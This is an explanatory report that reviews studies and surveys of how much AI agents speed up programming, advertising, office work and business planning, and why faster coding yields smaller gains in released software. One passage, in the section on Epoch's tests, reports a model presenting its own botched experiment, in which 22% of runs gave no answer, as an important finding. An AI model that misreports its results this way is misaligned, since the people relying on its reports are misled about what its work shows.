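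In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings, which go no faster. Without Claude Code, the coding would have taken 16 hours, and the whole day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight. The overall speedup is therefore 2.5 times rather than four.

Even 2.5 times may be too high, because it is based on what the researcher does now that coding takes less time. Suppose the researcher's eight-hour day before AI was also half coding and half meetings. AI would have cut the four hours of coding to one and the whole day to five, a speedup of only 1.6 times.

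The gain in value should lie between these two figures. With AI, the researcher could do the old mix of work 1.6 times over, so the mix they chose instead is presumably worth at least that much. Without AI, today's work would take 20 hours, so eight hours would have covered 40% of it. The researcher chose a different mix at the time, presumably worth at least as much as that 40%, so the value is now at most 2.5 times what it was. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses a general model in which a person divides a fixed amount of time among any number of tasks to get the most value.

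A few hours of work that AI greatly speeds up can distort the average. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a working week building a website with AI that would otherwise have taken 30 times as long. The other 36 hours of work go no faster. The week's speed gain is (36 + 120) / 40, or 3.9 times, even if few people visit the website.

### What people report about themselves

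This helps to explain why the 349 technical workers METR surveyed between February and April 2026 estimated that with AI they worked 3 times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Only a quarter of them were software engineers, and the largest group was academics and doctoral students.

Even the value figures are probably too high. Respondents estimated a value gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when Becker and colleagues were measuring a slowdown. The developers in that trial were different people doing different work, but they overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who were more likely to know about that result, reported the smallest value gains of any group. They may have corrected for the usual optimism, or overcorrected.

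METR also looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of 10 times or more for value. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described abilities that METR doubted agents had. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

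People report smaller gains when asked for hours saved instead of a speed multiple. In the JetBrains survey, the median reported saving from coding agents was 10 hours in the past week, and the middle half of answers ranged from 5 to 20. For someone working a 40-hour week, this means the same work would have taken 50 hours without agents, so they worked 1.25 times as fast. People who used agents only for coding reported a median saving of 3 hours, while those who also used them for at least two other kinds of work, such as research or data analysis, reported 10 hours.

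The respondents work for a company that sells coding agents, and they estimated their own savings. Their estimates also left out some of the time lost to AI use. More than half of those asked whether they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated said they had, and it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week.

Agarwal and colleagues also used data that didn't depend on anyone's impressions. They followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks and compared their commits with the number of tokens (the small units of text by which AI companies charge) they used in coding agents. An engineer who used twice as many tokens in one week as in another made only about 10% more commits. Engineers chose how much to use agents, so this comparison doesn't measure the agents' effect, and commits leave out research and planning. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat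 heavy use of agents as a sign of high output.

### Trials from 2026

Randomised evidence lags behind the tools. In May 2026, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* described the studies it reviewed as tests of autocomplete and conversational assistants rather than agents. Thomas searched again in August and found only four randomised studies of programmers: Cui and colleagues' study, Google's, METR's, and the one of 106 developers that detected no effect. There are also several smaller or less direct trials.

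In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to program a variant of noughts and crosses. They randomly assigned each student to use either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements.

All of the students then had to add features to their own game using only the chatbot. Those who had started with the agent had saved time on the first version, but they did little better than the others at this stage. They also scored much lower on questions about how their code worked. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which was already an old model, and the comparison was with a limited chatbot rather than no AI, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about current agents.

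The time saved can be small even when developers are doing unfamiliar work. Anthropic ran a randomised trial in which software developers learned a new Python library, a collection of ready-made code, with or without AI assistance. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that 52 engineers took part and that those with AI finished only marginally faster. The participants had a quiz on the library afterwards, so some may have taken the time to understand the AI's answers.

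Some kinds of programming are harder for agents. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports on two days of tests at a company. On the first day, two developers attempted each of six tasks with an agent and two without. On all six, the developers with the agent took at least as long as the others. In one 30-minute task, those without AI finished after 14 and 26 minutes, while both developers with the agent ran out of time. With so few people, a difference in skill could account for much of this.

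The largest of the new trials involved people who write code as part of another job. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic recruited social scientists who weren't yet using coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code. After six months, those 400 had started 14% more data-based projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

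Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the missing papers may still come. The comparison also understates the effect of regular use, because some people given free access don't use it and people in the control group could use AI too. A quarter of the control group used AI to clean data, compared with 34% of those with free access. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026.

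None of these trials compares professional programmers using the best agents of late 2026 with similar programmers working without agents. METR's pilot tested the agent closest to those, Fable 5, but its comparison group had Claude Opus 4.6.

### The range the evidence supports

The studies report their results in different units, so the table gives the main results as speed gains. A gain of 1 means no change, 2 means the work would have taken twice as long without AI, and anything below 1 is a slowdown. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The figure for Cui and colleagues rests on the assumption that hours and task sizes stayed the same.

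| Evidence | Tools | Speed gain | Probable error for programming today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, one set task | Early autocomplete | 2.3 | Task unusually well suited to AI |
| Cui and colleagues, normal work | Early autocomplete | 1.26 (1.06 to 1.46) | Too low, because the tools are old |
| Becker and colleagues, familiar projects | Agents of early 2025 | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) | Too low, because the tools are old and the developers knew the code |
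| METR repeat, returning developers | Agents of late 2025 | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) | Too low, because developers withheld tasks |
| METR repeat, new developers | Agents of late 2025 | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) | Too low, because developers withheld tasks |
| METR transcripts, seven people | Claude Code, January 2026 | 1.5 to 13 | Too high, because it covers only tasks people gave to AI |
| METR survey, median answer | Tools of early 2026 | 3 | Too high, because people overestimate and substitute tasks |
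| Agarwal and colleagues, median answer | Agents of mid-2026 | 1.25, for a 40-hour week | Unclear |

A reasonable estimate is that agents let professional programmers in late 2026 do the work they would have done anyway about 1.2 to 2 times as fast over a whole week. This range is a judgement rather than a calculation. The lower end is close to METR's result for returning developers, which probably understated the saving and came from weaker agents. The upper end is the highest median gain in value in METR's survey, and people have tended to overestimate how much AI helps them.

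Agents can plausibly make the individual tasks that people choose to hand over several times faster, and someone who runs several agents at once may gain more than tenfold. Small changes to code that a developer knows very well may go no faster. These gains are in writing code, and Demirer and colleagues found that only part of the gain reaches finished software, as did Chen and Stratton (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*.

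## How much faster marketing and business planning become, and with what results

People who write advertisements or business plans usually don't leave a dated record of their work, as programmers do, so researchers often give everyone the same amount of time and compare how much they produce, or how good it is. A gain in output can easily be converted into time saved, since someone who makes 50% more advertisements in an hour spends a third less time on each. Researchers can also check whether customers click or buy, a kind of test that is rare in studies of software.

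### Advertisements made with an AI partner

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, asked 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each person had 40 minutes in a shared online workspace with a partner, either another participant or an AI agent. An advertisement consisted of a headline, a main text, a short description and an image, either one of seven stock pictures or a new one generated with DALL-E 3. The agent could do anything a human partner could except submit the finished advertisement. It ran on GPT-4o in October 2024, so it was much weaker than the agents of late 2026.

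Participants made 11,024 advertisements, and those with the agent submitted 50% more per person than those with a human partner. The totals imply about 5.8 advertisements per person with the agent and 3.8 with a human partner, so a human pair finished between seven and eight in the same 40 minutes. At these rates, one person with the agent would need about 55 minutes to make eight advertisements, while a human pair would need about 42 minutes, or 84 minutes of labour. Replacing the human partner with an agent therefore reduced the labour needed for a given number of advertisements but increased the time until they were finished.

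Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it didn't measure how much the agent added to what one person could do. Some of the difference probably comes from the extra effort of working with a stranger, since both members of a human pair had to confirm each submission. The participants came from the general US population, and professional copywriters might gain less, since Ju and Aral cite earlier studies in which less skilled workers gained more from AI.

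People working with the agent did less of the writing themselves and more often described what they wanted. They sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs and made 73% fewer edits to the text. More of their messages gave instructions or suggestions, such as a request for a picture of a professional-looking person at a desk. In human pairs, more of the messages were simply friendly, such as an apology for going to get coffee.

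Friendliness seems to have helped only with human partners. In human pairs, people who sent a larger share of social and emotional messages made more advertisements. With the agent, people who kept to the task got better ratings for text and images. Ju and Aral didn't assign anyone a messaging style, though, so focused people may have made better advertisements anyway.

To measure quality, the researchers had 1,168 other people rate the advertisements on a seven-point scale. Text made with the agent scored 0.32 points higher than text made without it, while images scored 0.14 points lower. Raters said they were about equally likely to click on advertisements made with or without the agent. Ju and Aral suggest that GPT-4o wrote well but was poor at judging which pictures appeal to people, whereas two humans could argue until they found one they both liked.

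An AI model's ratings of the same advertisements showed no difference in image quality and a higher likelihood of clicks for the advertisements made with the agent. A company that relied on such a model to review its advertisements would have missed the weaker images.

Advertisements made with the agent were also more alike. Ju and Aral used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, and measured how far each one was from its group's average. Texts made with the agent were closer to their group's average. People who left more of the writing to the agent got better text on average, but also more uniform text. A company that tests twenty versions of an advertisement to find the best one learns less if all twenty resemble each other.

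### How the advertisements did on X

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media site X in January and February 2025. They put five in each of 400 campaigns and gave each campaign its own set of ZIP codes, so that campaigns didn't compete for the same audience. The advertisements appeared 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks.

On average, the two kinds of advertisement did about equally well. The click rate was about 1% lower for those made with the agent, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, of roughly 6% lower to 4% higher. Each click cost 12 cents more, against an average of $7.53, with an interval from 30 cents less to 53 cents more. People who clicked spent about the same time reading the report with either kind. A large difference in performance is therefore unlikely in either direction.

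Better text helped a little. Each additional point in the text rating was associated with a click rate about 3.5% higher. The agent raised the rating by about a third of a point, which corresponds to roughly 1% more clicks. At a click rate of about 0.14%, an advertisement would have to appear some 70,000 times to get 100 clicks, and the better text would add about one more.

The evidence on images is weaker. A one-point improvement went with a saving of 18 cents per click, but this could easily be chance.

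If advertisements made with the agent work as well as those made by human pairs, the agent's benefit is cheaper production. Participants received $9 each, or about $2.35 per advertisement in human pairs and $1.55 with the agent, not counting the cost of running the agent. The 80-cent saving is about a tenth of the price of one click. An agency would save more because it pays its staff much more than the participants received, but producing the advertisement may still be a small part of a campaign's cost.

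Making the advertisement can also be a small part of how long a campaign takes. The campaigns on X ran for two days each, while the average advertisement took less than 15 minutes to make. If the bicycle shop's owner wants to know which of two advertisements brings in more repairs, an agent can write both in a morning, but customers still need time to see them and respond.

### Office work and product ideas

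At least one experiment has directly measured how much time AI saves in office writing. Ju and Aral cite Noy and Zhang (2023), who found that AI cut the average time for mid-level professional writing tasks by 40% and raised quality by 18%. That makes the work about 1.7 times as fast, using a model from no later than 2023.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested AI on consultants' work in 2023. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) lists their study among the experiments in which AI helped people write better business text more quickly. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues also found that AI made people's work worse on some tasks, a pattern known as the jagged frontier. This pattern is hard to plan around because a consultant who has just saved time on a memo has no obvious warning that AI will make their work worse on the next task. The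 frontier also moves with every new model, so tasks that went badly in 2023 may go well now.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, in which 791 employees spent a working day on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Several independent evaluators judged the proposals, and the employees knew that business leaders would see the best ones.

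People working alone with AI produced work as good as that of pairs without it. If everyone used the time available, AI halved the labour needed but didn't shorten the day. Unlike Ju and Aral's experiment, this one included people who worked alone without AI, and they did worse than those who worked alone with it. AI also supplied some of what a colleague from another department would have contributed. Without it, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, while people with AI produced more balanced proposals whatever their background.

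AI helped mainly by improving people's initial ideas, and did little to help them choose among them. A bicycle shop owner with ten good suggestions still has to pick one, which may take longer than picking from three mediocre ones.

The quality of the proposals varied about as much with AI as without it. This and Ju and Aral's finding that AI makes output more uniform can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. Ten proposals can be very similar and still differ in quality, because one may get a crucial detail wrong.

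All of these experiments used models older than those of late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested recent models on its own staff's work. In the round it published in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning research projects. Each model got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and a single attempt, with no help from a person.

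The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it.

Meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't save 65% of the work, partly because the remaining criteria may be the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Someone would have to notice the mistake, raise the limit, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions. When Epoch asked for a graphic and gave many examples of its style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart. That suggests visual judgement was still a weakness two years after Ju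 and Aral's participants made their advertisements.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models all fell short of the standard for employees. Two of these models lead Epoch's index of benchmarks, so a model can do very well on benchmarks and still produce office work that someone has to correct.

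Epoch's test is strict because it measures whether a model can replace an employee without any help. A model that fails may still save plenty of time for a person who comments on its drafts. Models already pass on some tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

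### Business plans that evaluators prefer

A model can draft a business plan much faster than a founder can, but there is little good evidence on how much time this saves. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, write that AI can produce an industry analysis almost instantly, while a junior employee might need days. Their experiments compare the quality of the plans but don't measure how long they took to write.

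The researchers started with 309 applications to a European startup accelerator, a programme that gives new companies advice and money, in this case €30,000 each. They excluded incomplete applications and those in the local language, then randomly picked five that the accelerator had accepted and five it had rejected. The plan in each application described a problem, a solution, the market and a strategy for reaching customers. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the founder's description of the problem and had it write everything else.

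In February 2024, 250 people with investing experience rated all ten plans. For each plan, they saw either the founder's version or the model's, chosen at random and unlabeled. The researchers had corrected spelling and grammar in the founders' versions so that errors wouldn't give the model's versions an advantage.

The model's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher. Evaluators recommended accepting 57% of the founders' plans and about 62% of the model's, and on a scale from 0 to 100 they put their likelihood of investing about 2.5 points higher for the model's. These are modest differences, and they come almost entirely from the plans that the accelerator had rejected:

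| Change when GPT-3.5 wrote the plan | Plans the accelerator rejected | Plans the accelerator accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, in standard deviations | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Recommended for acceptance, in percentage points | +7 | +3 |
| Interested in meeting the founder, in percentage points | +8 | −2 |
| Likelihood of investing, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +5.9 | −0.8 |

GPT-3.5 therefore improved on weak plans and roughly matched good ones. The experiment has 2,500 ratings but only ten plans, five in each column, so another ten might have given a rather different result. Newer models would probably write better plans than GPT-3.5.

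A plan that evaluators prefer will not necessarily lead to a better business. *AI and strategic decision-making (generation experiment)* (2024), the experiment's advance registration in the AEA RCT Registry, lists only ratings and stated intentions as outcomes. Nobody invested money or carried out the model's plans.

Founders also have to write plans they can carry out, and a model doesn't. A plan for the bicycle shop might propose servicing the bicycles of every large employer in town. That reads well, but an evaluator has no way of knowing that the owner has only one mechanic and no contacts at those companies. The model was also given a problem that a founder had already identified, and finding a problem that people will pay to solve is a large part of starting a business.

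Evaluators scored the founders' plans that the accelerator had accepted about 0.55 standard deviations above those it had rejected, so they broadly agreed with the accelerator. But the accelerator was also judging startups at an early stage, and this agreement doesn't show that either the evaluators or the accelerator can predict which companies will succeed.

Investors often disagree with one another, too. In a second study, Csaszar and colleagues looked at 138 plans from a startup competition, each scored by three to five investors. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, individual investors agreed with one another at 0.25, and GPT-3.5's average score for a plan agreed with the investors' average at 0.51. The two figures aren't comparable, because averaging several scores removes much of the noise in individual ones.

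The study supports using a model for quick feedback on a draft much more than it supports using one to choose a business. If every applicant can produce a decent plan in minutes, investors will learn less about an applicant from a decent plan, and they may need to spend more time on interviews and customers' reactions.

### AI advice for businesses in Kenya

Two field experiments tracked real businesses. In Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave some small business owners an AI adviser. At INSEAD, a business school, researchers gave AI tools to all the startups in a programme and showed some of them how other companies had reorganised around AI. Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School worked on both experiments.

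| | Kenya | INSEAD programme |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 640 small firms, such as poultry farms and fast-food shops | 515 high-growth startups in many countries |
| What the treated group got | An adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4 | Case studies of companies that had reorganised around AI |
| What the control group got | A standard business guide | Workshops on general entrepreneurship |
| AI tools from the researchers | Only for the treated group | For both groups, with technical training |
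| What the comparison measures | The effect of AI advice | The effect of seeing where AI could be useful |

The Kenyan owners joined the study through Facebook advertisements that began in May 2023. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Owners could ask the adviser anything, and each answer contained three to five practical suggestions with reasons and instructions. One restaurant owner asked about changing the menu, and others asked how to motivate employees or raise healthy chickens.

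The researchers gave the control group a guide because an owner who receives any kind of help may think harder about the business or report better results to please the researchers. Because both groups received help, a difference in their results is more likely to come from the adviser.

Over the next two months, the researchers asked the owners four times about their revenue and profits and combined the answers into one index. On average, the adviser raised the index by 0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). Otis and colleagues point out that AI improved performance by about 0.5 standard deviations in experiments on writing and customer support, and their result rules out an effect that large here.

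The average combines two opposite effects. Owners whose businesses had performed below the median before the experiment did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those above it did about 15% better. The difference between the groups is fairly well established, but the stronger owners' gain (interval −0.02 to 0.38 standard deviations) is less certain than the weaker owners' loss (−0.15 to −0.03).

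In the working paper of February 2024, the researchers thought weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds that neither the questions nor the answers explain the difference, and instead attributes it to the advice owners chose to follow.

Suppose the adviser tells two restaurant owners to cut prices, advertise more or drop the dishes that lose money. One owner knows what each dish costs and might drop those that lose money, while the other might cut prices and lose money on every meal. The adviser saved both of them time coming up with options, but it didn't help them choose. Fast advice can even do harm if people act on it without examining it.

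### Startups that learned where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tests whether companies fail to benefit from AI because they don't know where to use it, which the paper calls the mapping problem. For example, a company might use AI for a customer service chatbot because that is the obvious use, when it would gain more from using it to set prices.

*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes the ten-week programme, which gave all 515 startups access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. Only the treated group saw the case studies, which showed how companies built around AI organise their production, teams and business models. One startup in the study then used AI for a whole chain of work that would normally need a dispatcher, a scheduler, a bookkeeper and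 someone to collect payments.

The treated startups found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower, while their demand for labour didn't change.

The startups' revenue rose far more than the number of tasks they completed. Programmers usually see the opposite, with their work gaining less in value than in speed. The startups' revenue may have risen more because the case studies led them to take on different tasks, some worth much more than the old ones. For example, a startup that finds a way to price its bids automatically may win contracts it would never otherwise have competed for.

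The gains were largest among the top tenth of companies, so the figure of 1.9 doesn't mean that a typical startup nearly doubled its revenue. For example, suppose nine companies in the control group earn $1,000 each and a tenth earns $11,000, for a total of $20,000. If nine companies in the treated group also earn $1,000 each but the tenth earns $29,000, the total is $38,000, or 1.9 times as much, even though nine of the ten earn no more than those in the control group. The real results may be less lopsided, but a few very successful companies can greatly raise such an average. The increase in completed tasks is probably a better guide to what an ordinary startup gained.

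### Why both results can hold

The Kenyan experiment compared AI advice with a business guide, whereas both groups in the INSEAD experiment had AI. Having AI therefore can't explain the 1.9-fold difference between the INSEAD groups. The case studies could have produced that whole difference by showing companies where to use AI, even if the tools alone did as little for the average startup as GPT-4's advice did for the average Kenyan business, where it had no clear effect.

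The startups could also build AI into their products and daily operations, where it did part of the work, while the Kenyan owners got suggestions. The startups' models were probably much better too, since the Kenyan adviser ran on a model from March 2023. And a startup that sells software or automated services can take on many more customers without hiring anyone, whereas a poultry farm or bicycle shop soon needs more chickens or another mechanic, so even excellent advice would rarely double its revenue in a few months.

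In the Kenyan experiment, AI helped the stronger businesses and left the weaker ones behind, but the INSEAD results may not fit that pattern. *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post about the INSEAD experiment, reports that startups with more customers or revenue at the outset didn't gain more than the others. If that is right, the companies at the top of the final ranking weren't simply those that had started ahead.

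The INSEAD programme also selected its startups for high growth, so it may have included few businesses like the ones that lost money in Kenya. Its organisers taught all the startups how to use the tools, whereas the Kenyan owners had to work out for themselves which suggestions suited their businesses.

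## Why large gains in writing code become small gains in released software

Faster coding helps users only once the software reaches them. Demirer and colleagues counted developers' weekly output at six stages, from lines of code through files changed, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. Their estimates for autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents add up to about 180% more commits, but only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

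### How the study compared developers

The researchers combined public GitHub records with confidential data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to find out when developers started using each tool. Microsoft's records showed who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete, and who later used its agent. For the other agents, they relied on public traces, such as Claude Code's instruction file.

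The study compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier who had opened a pull request at the same point in that year. People often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, so without this requirement the extra work would look like an effect of the tool. The comparison group for agents worked in 2024, when many developers already had autocomplete or a chatbot, so these estimates probably show what agents added to those older tools.

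The table shows the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over. A project is any repository that the developer changed that week, including old ones. The rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
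| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | +30% |

The sums combine estimates for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with estimates for people who adopted agents in 2025. They don't describe any one group that the researchers followed, and they are right only if the gains add together. The study has no separate release estimate for autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. But many people in the interactive group also used autonomous agents, so the 20% may include some of the effect of those agents.

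These figures average each person's percentage change, so occasional programmers affect them heavily. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, although together they make only 11% more commits. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. A full-time programmer's gain is likely to be closer to 62%.

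### How far to trust the 30%

Demirer and colleagues' checks showed that the output of adopters and their matches had moved in parallel before adoption. The 11% gain in pull requests from autocomplete is lower than the 26% that Cui and colleagues found in field experiments, but within that study's wide margin of error. The average commit didn't shrink, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

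Among developers who had started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain in commits stabilized at first and then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. This suggests that the later increase came from better models rather than from practice.

Another check applied the same method to two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run). GitHub Pro had no clear long-run effect on commits, while Docker adopters made 23% more. Even if busy periods explained all of Docker's 23%, interactive agents would still show a gain of about 86%.

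This check is much less reassuring for releases. Docker adopters published 12% more releases, a slightly larger increase than autocomplete adopters had. Subtracting that from the 20% increase for interactive agents leaves 8 percentage points, and both estimates are so uncertain that the true difference could be zero. Docker probably makes software easier to release, so subtracting its whole effect is a harsh test. Still, the evidence that AI raises commits is far stronger than the evidence that it raises releases.

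Claude Code adopters published 29% more releases, but the estimated change was close to zero for adopters of Copilot's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex. The difference may reflect who chose each tool rather than how good the tool was.

The release figures cover about 12% of the agent adoptions in the study, because the researchers could calculate a percentage change only for people who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. The figures therefore leave out anyone who published their first program because an agent made it possible, so the 30% could be too low for newcomers. The effect on releases also grew gradually, and 30 weeks may be too short to see all of it.

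The study covers only public repositories. In November 2025, these included only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, but 73% of those people's use of it. Demirer and colleagues also note that they have no direct measure of software quality and miss software that companies build for themselves.

Release counts also don't account for the size of each release. A team that publishes an update every month could put three times as much into each one without publishing more often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that four of the five coding agents it examined published 10 to 18 releases a week, compared with 0.8 for VS Code, a widely used code editor. One of them, OpenCode, averaged 39 small patches for each larger update, while VS Code averaged fewer than one. The comparison shows that release counts depend partly on policy. It doesn't show that AI made the coding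 agents' development faster, because these are young projects with different release habits.

### A model of the weak link

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues treat software as the product of six stages. The first produces lines of code. Each later stage combines what arrives from the stage before with effort at that stage, such as checking the code, fitting it together and deciding what to include:

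y(s) = [α × y(s−1)^ρ + (1 − α) × e(s)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here y(s) is the output of stage s, y(s−1) is the output of the previous stage, e(s) is the effort at stage s, and α sets how much weight y(s−1) and e(s) each get.

AI can add to the effort by helping a person get more done in an hour, as autocomplete does, or by doing the work and leaving the person to review it. In the second case, only the work the person has had time to review counts. If an agent writes ten pull requests and the developer can check only three, the agent has contributed three.

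The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. For a bicycle maker, frames and wheels have an elasticity of zero because extra frames are useless without wheels, while two equally good brands of brake cable have an infinite elasticity because either will do. An elasticity of 0.25 is close to the case of frames and wheels. If human effort became 10% more expensive relative to code, a company would raise its ratio of code to human effort by only about 2.5%.

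A simplified illustration with a single stage shows what this means for output. Let X be the code that arrives and H the human effort, with equal weights. An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3, so

Y = (0.5X^−3 + 0.5H^−3)^(−1/3)

Output starts at 1 when X and H are both 1. The 180% increase in commits corresponds to raising X to 2.8.

| Code arriving (X) | Human effort (H) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
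| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.36 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.27 |

With human effort fixed, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. Once code is plentiful, a 10% increase in human effort adds more than any further amount of code. The limit depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort. At 0.5, unlimited code would double output, and at 0.75 it would multiply it by eight. At 1 or above, output would have no limit, because enough code could make up for any shortage of human effort.

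### How well the model fits

The researchers estimated the elasticity from autocomplete alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. They put the 228% gain in lines into the model and looked for the values that best reproduced the gains at the other five stages. The best fit had an elasticity of about 0.25. It also gave the previous stage's output more weight than the illustration did, so a 1% increase in that output initially raises the next stage's output by about 0.75%.

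They then used the same values to predict what interactive agents would do if the agents also helped only with writing code. The predictions below come from putting the fitted values into the formula.

| Gain in | Autocomplete, predicted | Autocomplete, measured | Interactive agents, predicted | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% | 58% | 187% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% | 32% | 109% |
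| Pull requests | 19% | 11% | 20% | 65% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% | 9% | 20% |

Interactive agents wrote far more code than autocomplete did, but the model predicts almost the same gain in releases, because even unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.4% and autocomplete had already come close to that limit. Interactive agents did better than predicted at every stage, probably because they also help with later work, such as summarising changes and preparing them for review. By the same logic, a modest improvement late in the process can raise releases more than a huge one at the start.

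*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes the Craft suite, an open-source project to recreate 12 commercial programs, including Photoshop, Word and Excel. The project comes close to a real case of unlimited code. In 12 days, its contributors and their agents produced 2.6 million lines of code and 11,760 commits. The project's own roadmaps still listed all 12 programs as early test versions and rated the typical one as 50% ready for real work. But 12 days is very little time to finish a program like Photoshop, so the programs may still become ready.

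Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised and treat the fit as suggestive. The model has two parameters fitted to five averages, and it assumes the elasticity is the same at every stage. It also holds human effort fixed, but a developer who saves ten hours of coding can spend some of them on testing and releasing. The illustration suggests even a small shift of this kind would matter a lot.

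People failing to keep up with AI may not explain the whole pattern. Docker is not an AI tool, yet its adopters wrote 183% more lines, made 23% more commits and published 12% more releases, a pattern much like the one for autocomplete. Some of the shrinkage may therefore come from what is being counted. A developer can add thousands of lines in an afternoon by copying in a few large files, but few people would publish ten releases in that time. It is more plausible that a human bottleneck exists than that the figure of 0.25 is exact.

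### More apps, but no more use

Released software may also attract no users. Demirer and colleagues tracked new software in four marketplaces up to May 2026. Monthly releases on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, although that growth began before agents were common. Google Play had been shrinking for years, but its new apps recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. Releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

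For the first three of these marketplaces, the researchers totaled the use each month's new apps got in their first three months. They counted downloads for Android and Chrome, and ratings for Apple because they didn't have its download figures. Total use stayed flat on Apple and Android and continued an earlier decline on Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

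Market estimates for Apple's store look similar. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that about 600,000 new apps were released in 2025 and 560,000 in the first half of 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). Mendes (2026) reports in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* that releases doubled in that half-year while downloads rose just 2%.

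Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations that their data can't distinguish. The new apps may be worse, perhaps because their makers skipped the testing and polishing that AI doesn't speed up as much. Or they may be just as good, but people have limited attention and the stores can show only so many apps at the top of a search. In that case, doubling the number of apps would halve the average audience. Use may also lag behind releases, and the researchers had little more than a year of data from the period of coding agents.

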